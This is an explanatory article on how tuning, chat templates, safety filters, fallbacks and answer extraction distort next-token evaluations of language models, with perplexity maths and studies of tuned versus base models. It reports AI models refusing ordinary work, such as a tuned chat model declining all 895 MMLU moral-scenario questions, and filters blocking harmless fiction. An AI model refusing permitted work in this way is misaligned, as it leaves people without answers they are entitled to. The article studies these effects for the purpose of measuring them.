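# How safety filters, chat templates and answer formats distort next-token evaluations of language models, and how evaluators correct for them

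## What a next-token evaluation measures and what can get in its way

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and estimates the probability of every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Software can write whole replies by repeatedly picking from these probabilities. In a next-token evaluation, the evaluator tests the estimates by taking a text that a person wrote, hiding what follows a certain point, and checking how well the model predicts it.

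Next-token evaluation is fairly simple with a base model, which is trained only to predict text. But most people use tuned models, which are base models that developers have trained further to follow instructions, hold conversations and decline some requests. Developers also often run these models behind other software that can stop a reply altogether. Such a system can score badly because it predicts badly or because something came between its predictions and the score, and an evaluator can't tell which from a low score alone.

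### Tokens, probabilities and perplexity

Language models work with tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. A model estimates the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. This is written P(wᵢ | w<ᵢ) in Vassar College's lecture slides *Large Language Models Part 2* (2025), where wᵢ is token number i. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), the words "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" are likely to be followed by "blue", "green" or "clear", but not by "refrigerator".

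The idea goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 work. For decades, as Roland and So recount in *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026), researchers estimated the probabilities by counting how often one word follows another in a large collection of text, such as "me" after "Call" or "Ishmael" after "me". Today's models compute the probabilities with a neural network, which can use very long stretches of earlier text and handle sequences that never occurred in the collection.

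Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage. For any text of ordinary length the product is tiny, so evaluators add logarithms instead. The log-probability of a token is zero if the model was certain of it and grows more negative the less likely the model made it. With the sign flipped, the same quantity is the loss on that token, measured in nats when the logarithm is the natural one. Averaging the loss over a text of N tokens and undoing the logarithm gives perplexity:

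$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right)$$

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The average loss is ln 4 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if four tokens were equally likely. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

Perplexity depends partly on how the evaluator divides the test text. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* measures GPT-2, an early model that can take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, on the same text in two ways. Cutting the text into separate chunks of that length gives a perplexity of 19.44. Letting the chunks overlap, so that the model nearly always has at least 512 earlier tokens to predict from, gives 16.44. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, which complicates comparisons between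 models.

### LAMBADA, a test of the last word

LAMBADA is outdated as a measure of progress, but its simple design shows clearly what a next-token evaluation requires of a model. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, collected 10,022 passages from unpublished novels, each about 75 tokens long, and made the last word of each the prediction target. They wanted words that a reader can guess from the whole passage but not from its final sentence alone. To remove words that were even slightly easy to predict, they discarded a passage if any of four older language models gave its last word a probability of 0.00175 or more. They then paid people to guess the word, and kept a passage only if two people who read all of it guessed correctly and ten others who read only the final sentence did not. About one passage in 25 remained.

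In one LAMBADA passage, the narrator whispers a plea not to have to wear a set of chains. A man called Sergei looks surprised, and the text stops at "but he put down the". The missing word is "chains", and a prediction counts only if it matches that word exactly. Paperno and colleagues considered accepting synonyms and other plausible endings, but decided that judging them on such a scale would cost too much. No model they tried got more than 1 percent right.

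Four years later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported a score of 86.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3. Some of that came from how its developers posed the question. A LAMBADA passage doesn't indicate that the next word is the last one, so a model that predicts well will give some probability to words that continue the sentence, which lowers its score. Earlier evaluators had banned words that were unlikely to end a sentence. GPT-3's developers instead replaced the missing word with a blank and put several solved examples before the passage. This change raised the largest model's score by about 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. With only one solved example, the format produced lower scores than using no example.

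A year later a different team had trouble getting sensible scores on LAMBADA. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reports 6.2 percent for a base model, T5+LM, on the original passages, against 72.5 percent for a GPT-3 model of similar size. T0, a version of T5+LM tuned on tasks written as instructions, scored 27.8 percent with the fill-in-the-blank wording. Switching to the edition of the dataset that GPT-3's developers had used, with the same model and wording, raised the score by nearly 13 points, to 40.5 percent. The team left LAMBADA out of its evaluation.

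### Three ways of reading an answer

An evaluator can get an answer from a model in more than one way, and the method used determines which kinds of interference can affect the score.

In log-likelihood scoring, the evaluator supplies both a passage and its true continuation, then adds up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the continuation. The model generates no text. In lm-evaluation-harness' *LM Base Class*, part of a widely used open-source testing program, such a request returns the summed log-probability and a yes or no for whether the model would have produced exactly this continuation by taking the most likely token at every step. A last-word test can use either value. A related request scores an entire document for perplexity.

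First-token scoring suits multiple-choice questions. The evaluator lists the options under labels such as A, B, C and D, and takes the label with the highest probability of being the first token of the reply as the model's answer. Evaluators can instead compare the probabilities of the options' full wording.

In generated-text scoring, the model writes a reply, and the evaluator searches it for an answer and compares that answer with the right one. This method uses the most compute because the model has to run once for every token it writes, while scoring a fixed continuation takes a single run.

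Different evaluation methods can rank the same models differently. *From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025) compared methods on eight base models of up to about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), following each through its training. On trivia questions, choosing among full-text options ranked the models in nearly the same order as grading their written answers, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 1.00 depending on how the wrong options were created. Using only the log-likelihood of the right answer nearly reversed the order, with a correlation of −0.90. On school mathematics, every method had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the written answers. Eight small models are a limited sample, but they were base models, so refusals and conversation formats were not involved. A model can evidently raise the probability of a right answer without getting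 more answers right, or get more right without raising that probability, because what it writes also depends on the probabilities of other possible answers.

The methods also differ in the access they require. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour, can compute all the probabilities. This is harder over a network. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* requires a service that continues raw text, rather than a chat service, and that can return log-probabilities for the text the evaluator sent in. First-token scoring needs only the probabilities at the start of the reply, and generated-text scoring needs only the reply itself.

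In late 2026, many of the best-known chat services return only the text of the reply, without log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for log-probabilities unless they have turned off the model's reasoning, which is possible with some cheaper models in the family but not with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* says that when a request written in OpenAI's format asks for log-probabilities, that setting is ignored and the corresponding field in the response is always empty. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt asked why log-probabilities worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with its successors. The answer was that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intentional.

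Part of the explanation is probably technical. A model that reasons before it answers first writes a long text that the user may never see. The probability of its answer depends on that text, so there is no single probability to report. Companies may also have a commercial motive, since log-probabilities make it easier for outsiders to train a copy of the model.

The same services restrict temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Evaluators usually set it to zero so that the model always picks the most likely token. According to Anthropic, Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any temperature below 1, and OpenAI tells developers to leave the setting out whenever reasoning is on. Each answer is then a random draw from the model's predictions, so the evaluator has to repeat the question many times to estimate which answers are likely.

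### Six layers between the prediction and the score

On its way from the model's learned predictions to a number in a results table, an answer can pass through six layers. In order:

1. Tuning works inside the weights and changes the probabilities themselves. It may, for instance, move probability from the next word of a story to the opening of a refusal, or to a friendly remark about the story.
2. The system prompt is a set of instructions placed ahead of the conversation. Evaluators do not always control its position. When a request in OpenAI's format reaches a Claude model, Anthropic's software gathers all system instructions, wherever they stood, and moves them to the top.
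3. The chat template is the set of special tokens and role labels that wrap a prompt into a conversation before the model reads it. With a template, a sentence that breaks off in mid-story becomes somebody's message, and the next token becomes the start of a reply to it.
4. The format instruction says what the answer should look like, for example "reply with the missing word only". A model can predict the right word and still break the rule.
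5. The safety filter is a separate program that screens the prompt or the output and can stop or replace the reply. It leaves the model's probabilities as they were.
6. Answer extraction is the evaluator's own code, which finds the answer in the reply and compares it with the right one. A careless extractor will mark "The missing word is chains." as wrong because it expected "chains".

When an evaluator scores fixed text on downloaded weights, tuning always affects the results, but the evaluator can decide whether to add a system prompt, a template or a format instruction. The company's filter isn't involved, and there is no reply to extract an answer from. If the evaluator sends the same passages to a chat service instead, all six layers may affect the results at once, and the evaluator often can't switch off the ones the company controls.

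### Refusals and blocks

Two of these layers can leave the evaluator without an answer, and the results are easy to confuse. In a refusal, the model itself writes that it will not do the task. Its own probabilities produced those words, so a refusal is evidence about the model, even if poor evidence about how well it predicts stories. In a block, a safety filter stops the exchange, and the model may have been about to write the right word.

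The services' terminology adds to the confusion. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three cases. When a filter steps in, the response has the stop reason "refusal". When the model declines in its own words, the response is ordinary text. When a request fails an input check, such as the one for copyright, the service returns an error. An evaluator who counts "refusal" codes therefore counts the filter's blocks but misses every refusal the model wrote itself.

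Blocks are also easy to miss because a blocked request comes back as a success, and in large batches the service lists it among the requests that succeeded. In the example in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* of a response blocked before the model has written anything, the content is empty and a separate field names the policy area. A script that reads only the content will compare an empty string with "chains" and record a wrong prediction. If the evaluator has turned on a fallback, a second model answers when the filter blocks the first. The script will then find a word, perhaps the right one, but will credit it to the wrong model unless it also reads the field that names the model that answered.

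Harmless requests can trigger these filters, as Anthropic acknowledges for several policy areas. One of these areas is a general category for harms outside biology, computer attacks and a few other named subjects, which would presumably include a violent scene from a novel. Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output only in areas where it has measured few false alarms, and as of September 2026 the general category is not one of them.

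Google Cloud gives the reason for stopping in more detail. Its codes include one for content that may violate safety policies, one for terms on a blocklist, and one for output that may recite an existing source. The recitation code is awkward for a next-token evaluation on published books, because a correct answer recites the source. Predicting a single last word is unlikely to trigger it, but a request to continue a well-known novel for a page might.

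### One word under each kind of scoring

Take a story that breaks off after "She opened the kitchen drawer and took out the". A base model gives "knife", the author's word, a probability of 0.40, more than any other word. The developer then tunes the model, and the tuned version puts 0.50 on the first token of a refusal and halves the probability of everything else. "Knife" falls to 0.20. If "spoon" had 0.10 before, it now has 0.05. (For simplicity, the base model gave the refusal no probability at all.)

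| What the evaluator measures | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on "knife" | 0.916 nats | 1.609 nats |
| Best candidate among the story's possible next words | "knife" | "knife" |
| Most likely reply | "knife", scored 1 | a refusal, scored 0 |
| Share of random draws that begin with "knife" | 40% | 20% |

The ranking of candidate words has not changed, and the loss has risen by ln 2, or 0.693 nats, as it does whenever a probability halves. But if the evaluator scores only the most likely reply, the score drops from full marks to zero. Log-likelihood scoring can show the same drop if the evaluator uses the yes-or-no value that the testing program returns with the log-probability, because "knife" is no longer the model's most likely output. Scores from randomly sampled replies fall by an amount in between. An evaluator with access to the probabilities can also recover the original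 value here by excluding the refusal and dividing 0.20 by the remaining 0.50, which gives 0.40.

If the evaluator instead scores a fixed passage of 100 tokens, and this is the only place where a refusal competes with the story, the extra 0.693 nats average out to about 0.007 nats per token. A perplexity of 10 would rise to 10.07. So the same change in the model can ruin a last-word test and barely affect the perplexity of a passage. A last-word test in a chat format is especially vulnerable because the one word it scores comes at the start of the reply, where a refusal would also begin.

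The figure is small because it assumes that a refusal is likely at only one token. That is plausible for fixed text, since each further token of the story makes a refusal less likely to start at the next one, but it need not hold for every model. If half the probability went to a refusal at each of the 100 tokens, the loss would rise by 0.693 nats per token and the perplexity would double. It is also a simplification to assume that tuning halves the probability of every other token equally. Tuning might lower the probability of "knife" much more than that of "spoon", which would change the ranking too, and excluding the refusal would then no longer recover the base model's predictions.

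## Three views of what the score should describe

Suppose a tuned model scores badly on a last-word test because half of its replies are refusals. Whether the score is misleading depends on what the evaluator wanted it to describe. Some evaluators want to know how well a network has learned to predict text. Others want to know how a tuned model answers people, or what a customer gets from a company's service. The same refusals can be a measurement error for one of these purposes and a valid finding for another.

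### Scoring the probabilities

One argument for scoring probabilities comes from linguistics. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) argue that evaluators can measure what a model has learned about language by reading its next-token probabilities directly. Asking the model in words also requires it to interpret a question about its predictions and report on them, so it may fail to report a pattern it has learned.

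For a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", a direct test compares the probabilities the model gives to "is" and "are" as the next word. A prompted test puts the same fragment inside a question about which word is most likely to come next. A model that handled the question perfectly would give the same probabilities in both tests, but a real model may give different ones.

Hu and Levy compared the two approaches on six models, with tasks ranging from predicting the last word of a sentence to picking the more grammatical of two sentences. They measured probabilities in every condition, so any difference came from the wording, not from answer extraction. The direct test nearly always gave the best results, and prompted results agreed less with direct ones the further the task moved from plain next-word prediction. There were exceptions, such as the smallest model, which predicted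 last words better when given an instruction. The models are old, none was a chat model, and the prompts contained no solved examples, so the gap may differ in size for current models. The warning about failures still holds, since a model that fails a prompted test may have failed only at the reporting step.

Hu and Levy connect this to an old distinction in linguistics between competence (what a speaker knows about a language) and performance (what the speaker does with it on a given occasion). They suggest that the probabilities a model assigns to sentences correspond to its competence, and that its answers to prompts correspond to its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir had argued against such a distinction for language models, because their behaviour directly reflects their competence and extra time doesn't help them. Hu and Levy answer that models can correct errors when the prompt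 includes examples or leaves room for reasoning. That fits their distinction but doesn't prove it, because examples can also teach a model something new.

They still consider prompting useful. It suits open-ended answers and questions that are hard to turn into a comparison of probabilities, and it lets people without technical training run tests.

Other evaluators score probabilities for more practical reasons. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, tested 30 downloadable models on 3,300 quiz questions in six European languages and another 5,340 in French only. For each question they computed the log-likelihood of four possible answers and took the highest as the model's choice. This spared them from generating replies and deciding which ones meant the same thing despite different wording, and it let them compare models and languages directly. They left out the chat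 template in their main experiments because some of the models had none. But many of the models had been tuned to use a different format from the one in the test, and a second run with templates changed the ranking. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) adds that scoring probabilities gives a deterministic result.

Probabilities also give a graded measure. A model's probability for the right answer may rise steadily during training, but its accuracy doesn't improve until that answer becomes more probable than the others. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) looked for scores that rise as training proceeds, are clearly above chance and rank models consistently. On 26 base models of 2 billion parameters, the probability of the right answer did better than other measures in 93 percent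 of comparisons. On three larger models the figure was 63 percent, so the advantage seems to shrink once models answer well above chance.

Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a measure of progress can be smooth without measuring the right thing. The nearly reversed trivia ranking that Hangya, Küch and Gold found is a reason not to rely on the probability of the right answer alone to predict which model will answer more questions correctly.

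Probabilities are hard to replace for psycholinguists, who study how people process language, because their theory holds that readers spend longer on less predictable words. The theory measures unpredictability by surprisal, the loss on a word computed with base-2 logarithms. In *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023) modelled people's reading times from word length and frequency, then measured how much adding surprisal improved the fit. Surprisal from each of the 26 language models they tried improved it. Asking tuned models how hard a word is to process worked less well than using probabilities. According to the review of earlier work in *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026), surprisal predicts reading times in eleven languages, and in English the relation holds across more than 2.2 million data points.

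*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that as models become more powerful, their surprisal fits human reading times less well, so the best predictor of text is evidently not the best model of a reader. This affects which model a psycholinguist should choose, but they still need its probabilities.

Kuribayashi and colleagues also excluded the first word of every sentence from their analysis. Tuned models tend to assign high probability there to phrases such as "Sure, here is my answer", which is unrelated to how people read.

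### Scoring what the tuned model writes

The information that the psycholinguists discarded matters a great deal to evaluators who study how models behave in conversation. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) note that a model may begin its reply to a multiple-choice question with "Sure", or decline to answer, but first-token scoring still records an option letter. In their tests, that letter often differed from the answer in the written reply, in more than 60 percent of cases for one model. They conclude that such scores don't show how a model behaves with users, and they recommend reading the reply. Their argument is especially strong for surveys of models' moral beliefs and political opinions, because researchers running those surveys usually want to know what a model tells people.

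A second paper from largely the same group, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), argues that probability scoring made sense for older models. Some, such as BERT, had a final layer that could only choose among the available options. Evaluators compared probabilities for base models such as GPT-3 because these models followed instructions too poorly for their continuations to be read as answers. With a tuned model, an evaluator can ask the question and read the answer. Its written answers may also be steadier. For three of the four models tested, they changed less than the first-token answers when the question contained typos or the options appeared in a different order.

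In the same paper, Llama2-7b-Chat, a small tuned model from Meta, refused all 895 questions on moral scenarios in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. First-token scoring still assigned it an accuracy on those questions. An evaluator interested in what users receive would be right to object that a person who asked them would have received no answer. An evaluator interested in what the model had learned about moral judgements would also be right to say that the refusals don't reveal it.

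This evidence is mostly about option letters. *My Answer is C* didn't test the log-likelihood of whole answers, the method used for the trivia questions, though its authors suspect it has similar problems and call for studies. Reading replies also introduces errors. In the same paper, simple string matching correctly identified the chosen option in only 55 percent of replies, compared with 99 percent for a classifier trained for the purpose.

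Many evaluators choose a method based on the access they have to a model rather than what they would prefer to measure. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of mathematics questions, uses log-likelihood for models with downloadable weights and generated text for closed models. Comparing the two groups therefore means comparing the probabilities some models assign to answers with the answers others write. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) avoids this by asking all nine of its models to reply with a single letter, because their providers don't all return log-probabilities. Some of the replies were unusable. In one sample, eight models gave a readable letter at least 97.8 percent of the time, but GPT-5.4 mini did so only 82.5 percent of the time because it sometimes wrote out reasoning first.

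### Scoring the service

In June 2026, evaluators had to decide whether a score should reflect a company's filters as well as its model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Claude Mythos 5 model with added safeguards. Filters screened each prompt for topics in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. Developers who called the model from their own programs got no answer to those prompts unless they had turned on a fallback.

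DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes a choice between a "pure" evaluation, which tries to measure Fable 5 without help from Opus 4.8, and a "practical" one, which includes refusals and fallbacks. The testers handled it differently:

- Artificial Analysis counted the fallback's answers and published a blended score.
- Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with the fallback's answers and one that counted every blocked item as a failure.
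- The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, reported the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone and also a composite of all tasks.
- ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests, for a separate reason: Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, which would have exposed private test questions.

A tester might want a score that reflects only Fable 5, because a leaderboard entry under that name should presumably describe that model, and a blended score also includes answers from Opus 4.8. But outsiders couldn't obtain such a score. Counting blocked items as failures removes Opus 4.8's answers, but the filter still affects the result. Leaving those items out changes the test, because the filter doesn't choose them at random. A clean measurement would have required the model without its filters, Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not released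 to the public.

Supporters of a practical measure argue that a score without the filters would describe a version of the model the public can't use. DeepLearning.AI argues that evaluators should report how much of a model's capability its users receive. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) took this position when it tested coding agents under the security restrictions common in companies. It kept Fable 5's default fallback because "the gated route is what an organization deploys". A company choosing a coding agent would want to know how that route performs.

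*HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test of medical questions, likewise treats a refusal as a failure because it leaves the user without a substantive answer. It also warns that differences in refusal rates may reflect providers' policies and not just models' capabilities. This mattered little in practice, because none of the four models checked refused more than half a percent of questions overall.

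A weakness of scoring the service is that Anthropic can retune its filters at any time, so a score needs a date. Evaluators also need to state how they reached the model. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, sent questions to Fable 5 through Anthropic's developer interface. They checked the 1,945 unanswered items for signs that requests had fallen back to Opus 4.8 and found none, as one would expect if the fallback was off. A person who asked the same questions in Anthropic's app would probably have received many answers from Opus 4.8.

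Okonkwo and colleagues reported accuracy with and without the unanswered items, and concluded that Fable 5's usefulness in biomedicine was limited mainly by its willingness to engage, not its capability. "Willingness" is misleading because, in most of the unanswered items, the service stopped the exchange before returning any text, which suggests that a filter blocked them, not that the model refused. The finding is important for a doctor who wants to use the service, but it provides little evidence of what Fable 5 itself would have written.

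### Three objects and what counts as an error

The first approach measures learned predictions, which are the probabilities a network assigns to human-written text. The second measures the tuned model, which is the network as it replies in its own chat format. The third measures the deployed service, which is everything that determines what a user receives, including the filter and any fallback.

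The story that breaks off at "She opened the kitchen drawer and took out the" shows that the same event can be a measurement error for one object and a result about another.

| Event | Learned predictions | Tuned model | Deployed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning moves half the probability to a refusal | Error | Result | Result |
| The filter blocks the passage | Error | Error | Result |
| A fallback model supplies "knife" | Error | Error | Result |
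| The evaluator's code misses "knife" in a correct reply | Error | Error | Error |

Evaluators who hold any of the three views can agree about the last row. In the other rows, calling a score distorted assumes a view of what it should describe, and much of the disagreement about scores probably arises because evaluators don't state that view.

### What the choice depends on

The choice among these views depends partly on what the score is for, which no experiment will settle. A psycholinguist and a company buying software need different numbers, but experiments can measure how far those numbers differ.

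What the score should describe depends largely on what tuning does. If tuning only adds refusals and pleasantries, an evaluator can exclude them, as in the "knife" example. If it changes which words the model expects in a story, the base model and the tuned model need separate scores. Some evidence suggests that tuning does more than add pleasantries. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that tuned models from three families gave lower likelihood to people's responses in psychology experiments than their base models did. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that tuning made models' answers less sensitive on average to the differences they were supposed to detect, but not for every model or kind of text.

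A chat template may reveal a tuned model's ability, or it may change the task from continuing a story to replying to a message. When a model breaks a format rule, the evaluator needs to know whether it failed to find the right answer or found it and lost credit only for the format.

How much filters matter depends on how often they block ordinary fiction. If they block one passage in ten thousand, the service and the tuned model will get almost the same score. If they block one in ten, the scores can differ widely, and it then matters whether the blocked passages are harder to predict than the rest. Anyone who wants to rank base models and tuned models together has to find out whether any unit of measurement means the same thing for both.

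## Does tuning change what a model predicts, or only what it says?

In most of the pairs that researchers have compared, the tuned model predicts human text somewhat worse than its base model does. This suggests that tuning does more than add refusals and pleasantries, since those alone would not make a model worse at predicting the middle of a story. The difference is large for some models and close to zero for others, so evaluators can't apply a standard correction.

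### How tuning moves probability

Most developers tune a model in two stages. In the first, supervised tuning, they continue the base model's training on example prompts with good replies. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from a narrower range of text. The base model was trained on novels, news, forum arguments and much else. The examples are mostly helpful replies in a similar voice, often with only one reply per prompt, so the tuned model assigns more probability to text of that kind.

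Reward optimisation trains a language model to earn reward rather than to match human text. As Hamilton (2024) explains in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, developers first train a separate reward model to pick the reply that people would prefer, then adjust the language model so that its replies earn more reward. If people prefer one reply slightly but consistently, the language model earns the most reward by giving that reply every time, however varied human writing is.

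To limit such changes, developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, which is either the base model or its supervised-tuned version. Let P₀(y) be the starting model's probability for a reply y, r(y) the reward for that reply, and β the strength of the penalty. The probabilities that best balance reward against penalty are

$$P_{\text{tuned}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

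where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the story about the kitchen drawer, the base model gave "knife" a probability of 0.40 and "spoon" 0.10. Suppose the reward model scores the spoon version one point higher because it is less violent. If β is 1, the odds of "spoon" against "knife" rise by a factor of 2.72, and "knife" is still more likely. If β is 0.5, they rise by a factor of 7.39, and "spoon" becomes nearly twice as likely as "knife".

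The penalty also gives variety only limited protection. Developers average it over text that the tuned model produces, so it is high when that model writes something the starting model found very unlikely, but much lower when it stops writing something the starting model found likely. If tuning removed "knife", which had a probability of 0.4, and scaled up the other words in proportion, the penalty would be −ln 0.6, or about 0.51 nats before multiplying by β, while the loss on "knife", the author's word, would be infinite.

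OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contained an early sign that tuning changes a model's probabilities. Before tuning, the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers it gave a probability of 80 percent were right about 80 percent of the time. After tuning, its probabilities matched its accuracy less well.

A year later, Hamilton compared 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, using prompts that varied the supposed author's education, ethnicity, gender and other traits. The most heavily tuned model, gpt-3.5-turbo, wrote the most repetitive stories and kept using names such as Amara whatever author the prompt described. The comparison included no base model, and stories written on request don't show how well a model would predict someone else's story.

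### Loss on professional fiction

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on fiction. Sui tested 28 downloadable models on two collections of short stories, one from *The New Yorker* and one from workshops for skilled writers. For each sentence, Sui gave the model the whole story up to that point and measured its loss on the author's sentence and on a continuation the model wrote itself, with the same number of tokens. There were 9,074 such pairs per model from *The New Yorker* and 22,992 from the workshops.

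The study's simplest measure is the loss on the author's text divided by the loss on the model's own text. For base models on *New Yorker* stories, this ratio was between 2.12 and 2.33. Tuning raised it from 2.21 to 3.90 for Google's small Gemma-3-4B but lowered it from 2.17 to 2.13 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Across eleven pairs of base and tuned models, each tested on both collections, the ratio rose significantly in 18 of 22 comparisons. The exceptions were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Larger models changed less. In the OLMo-2 family, tuning raised the ratio by 38 percent at 7 billion parameters and by 8 percent at 32 billion.

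Sui relies more on pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the preceding story raises a sentence's log-probability compared with seeing the sentence alone. Every model's own sentences depended more on the preceding story than the authors' sentences did. Tuning significantly widened this difference in 14 of 22 comparisons. Results were mixed for a variant that gives special weight to hard-to-predict tokens, where tuning widened the gap in 12 comparisons.

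The loss ratio can be misleading in a next-token evaluation because it rises if a model gives higher probability to its own text, even if its predictions of human text stay the same. Sui's appendices list each model's loss on its own text and the gap between that and its loss on the author's text, so adding the two gives an approximate loss on the author's text. The table shows the change from base to tuned model on *New Yorker* stories, with losses in nats per token.

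| Model | Loss ratio | Loss on its own text | Loss on the author's text (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.21 → 3.90 | 1.14 → 0.76 | 2.50 → 2.94 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 2.20 → 3.30 | 1.16 → 0.91 | 2.53 → 2.99 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.18 → 3.01 | 1.11 → 0.91 | 2.40 → 2.70 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 2.15 → 2.32 | 1.04 → 0.97 | 2.20 → 2.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.17 → 2.13 | 1.10 → 1.21 | 2.37 → 2.54 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.12 → 2.07 | 1.06 → 1.10 | 2.23 → 2.25 |

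Gemma-3-4B got worse at predicting the authors' sentences after tuning. Its loss on them rose by about 0.44 nats, which takes perplexity from roughly 12 to 19. But its ratio rose mostly because its loss on its own text fell. If its loss on the authors' sentences had stayed at 2.50, the ratio would still have risen to about 3.3. Llama-3.1-8B's loss on the authors' sentences also rose, by about 0.17 nats. Its ratio doesn't show this decline, and even fell slightly, because its loss on its own text rose as well.

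The same sum gives a higher loss on human text after tuning for all eleven pairs, by 0.02 to 0.46 nats. These figures are rough because they come from adding medians, and the changes for Mistral-Small-24B and OLMo-2-32B are too small to distinguish from zero. The absolute levels are also uncertain. For the tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the *New Yorker* sentences, the sum gives 2.54 nats, but Sui reports a median loss of 3.11 nats in a separate check and doesn't explain the difference.

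The software introduced another error because it returned exact probabilities only for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. When the token in the human text was not among them, Sui assigned it a log-probability 2 nats below the lowest of the 20. Sui argues that the true value is usually lower still, so the estimates understate the loss on human text. That is plausible, but the substitution can still distort a comparison of base and tuned models. If tuning lowers the probability of the 20th token, the estimated loss on a token outside the top 20 rises even if that token's true probability has not changed.

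Sui gave each model only the story, with no chat template, system prompt or instruction. Base and tuned models therefore did the same task, although the tuned models did it outside their usual format. The study also reports a manual check which found that all the tuned models' outputs were valid continuations of the stories, so refusals and chatty openings are unlikely to explain the results.

The study's main finding, that human writing is two to four times as surprising as model writing, depends heavily on each model scoring its own text. When the tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored continuations by four other tuned models, the ratio of human to model loss was only 1.02 to 1.16. For eight tuned models scoring their own text, the median ratio was similar across genres, at 3.11 for amateur stories, 3.07 for student essays and 3.31 for news. Only the measures of dependence on earlier text showed a wider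 gap between human and model writing for stories.

Sui attributes the effect of tuning to reward models that give higher scores to confident, unambiguous replies and to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but did not test either cause. The penalty seems a doubtful cause because it pulls the model back towards its starting probabilities, though it may do little to stop the model from dropping unusual continuations.

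### How well tuned models predict readers

In their 2023 study of reading times, Kuribayashi and colleagues also measured models' perplexity on the texts people had read. On one of their two collections, tuning raised the perplexity of LLaMA-2 7B from 76 to 153 and that of Falcon 40B from 78 to 93. (These figures are per word, so they aren't comparable with the per-token losses above.) But an early GPT-3.5 model, which was also tuned, had a perplexity of 73, against 80 for the GPT-3 model closest to it.

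Compared with their base models, the tuned Falcon models fit reading times better, while the tuned LLaMA-2 models often fit them worse. Models with higher perplexity generally fit reading times better, so the tuned models, which had higher perplexity, should have fit better too. In 32 of 34 comparisons, they fit worse than the trend among base models would predict at the same perplexity. Telling the tuned models to complete the sentence didn't change this pattern. The analysis left out the first word of each sentence, so a tendency to open with pleasantries can't explain it.

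Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023) compared 17 tuned models with 8 base models in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*. They correlated the models' word-by-word predictions with the reading times of 179 people. For half of the tuned models, tuning left the correlation unchanged or reduced it. Yet tuning made the models' internal activity about 6 percent better at predicting brain scans of people reading or hearing the same kind of material. So tuning may improve a model's internal representation of a text without making its next-word probabilities better at predicting reading times.

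However, reading times test prediction indirectly. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) describes an experiment with sentences that mislead readers partway through, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell". Before extra training on such sentences, GPT-2 small accounted for 7 to 19 percent of readers' slowdown, depending on the type of sentence. Afterwards, it accounted for 73 to 83 percent on sentences it had not seen. Its fit to reading times on ordinary text also improved, but its perplexity on one collection of stories rose from 53 to 80.

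*Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, the closest later replication, tested how well models predict people's behaviour in experiments rather than their reading times. It used transcripts from 208,021 participants, with about 26 million responses such as key presses and choices. Instruction-tuned models predicted these responses worse than their base models by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and reasoning-tuned models by 0.14. These effects are small, but the base model did better in nearly every direct comparison.

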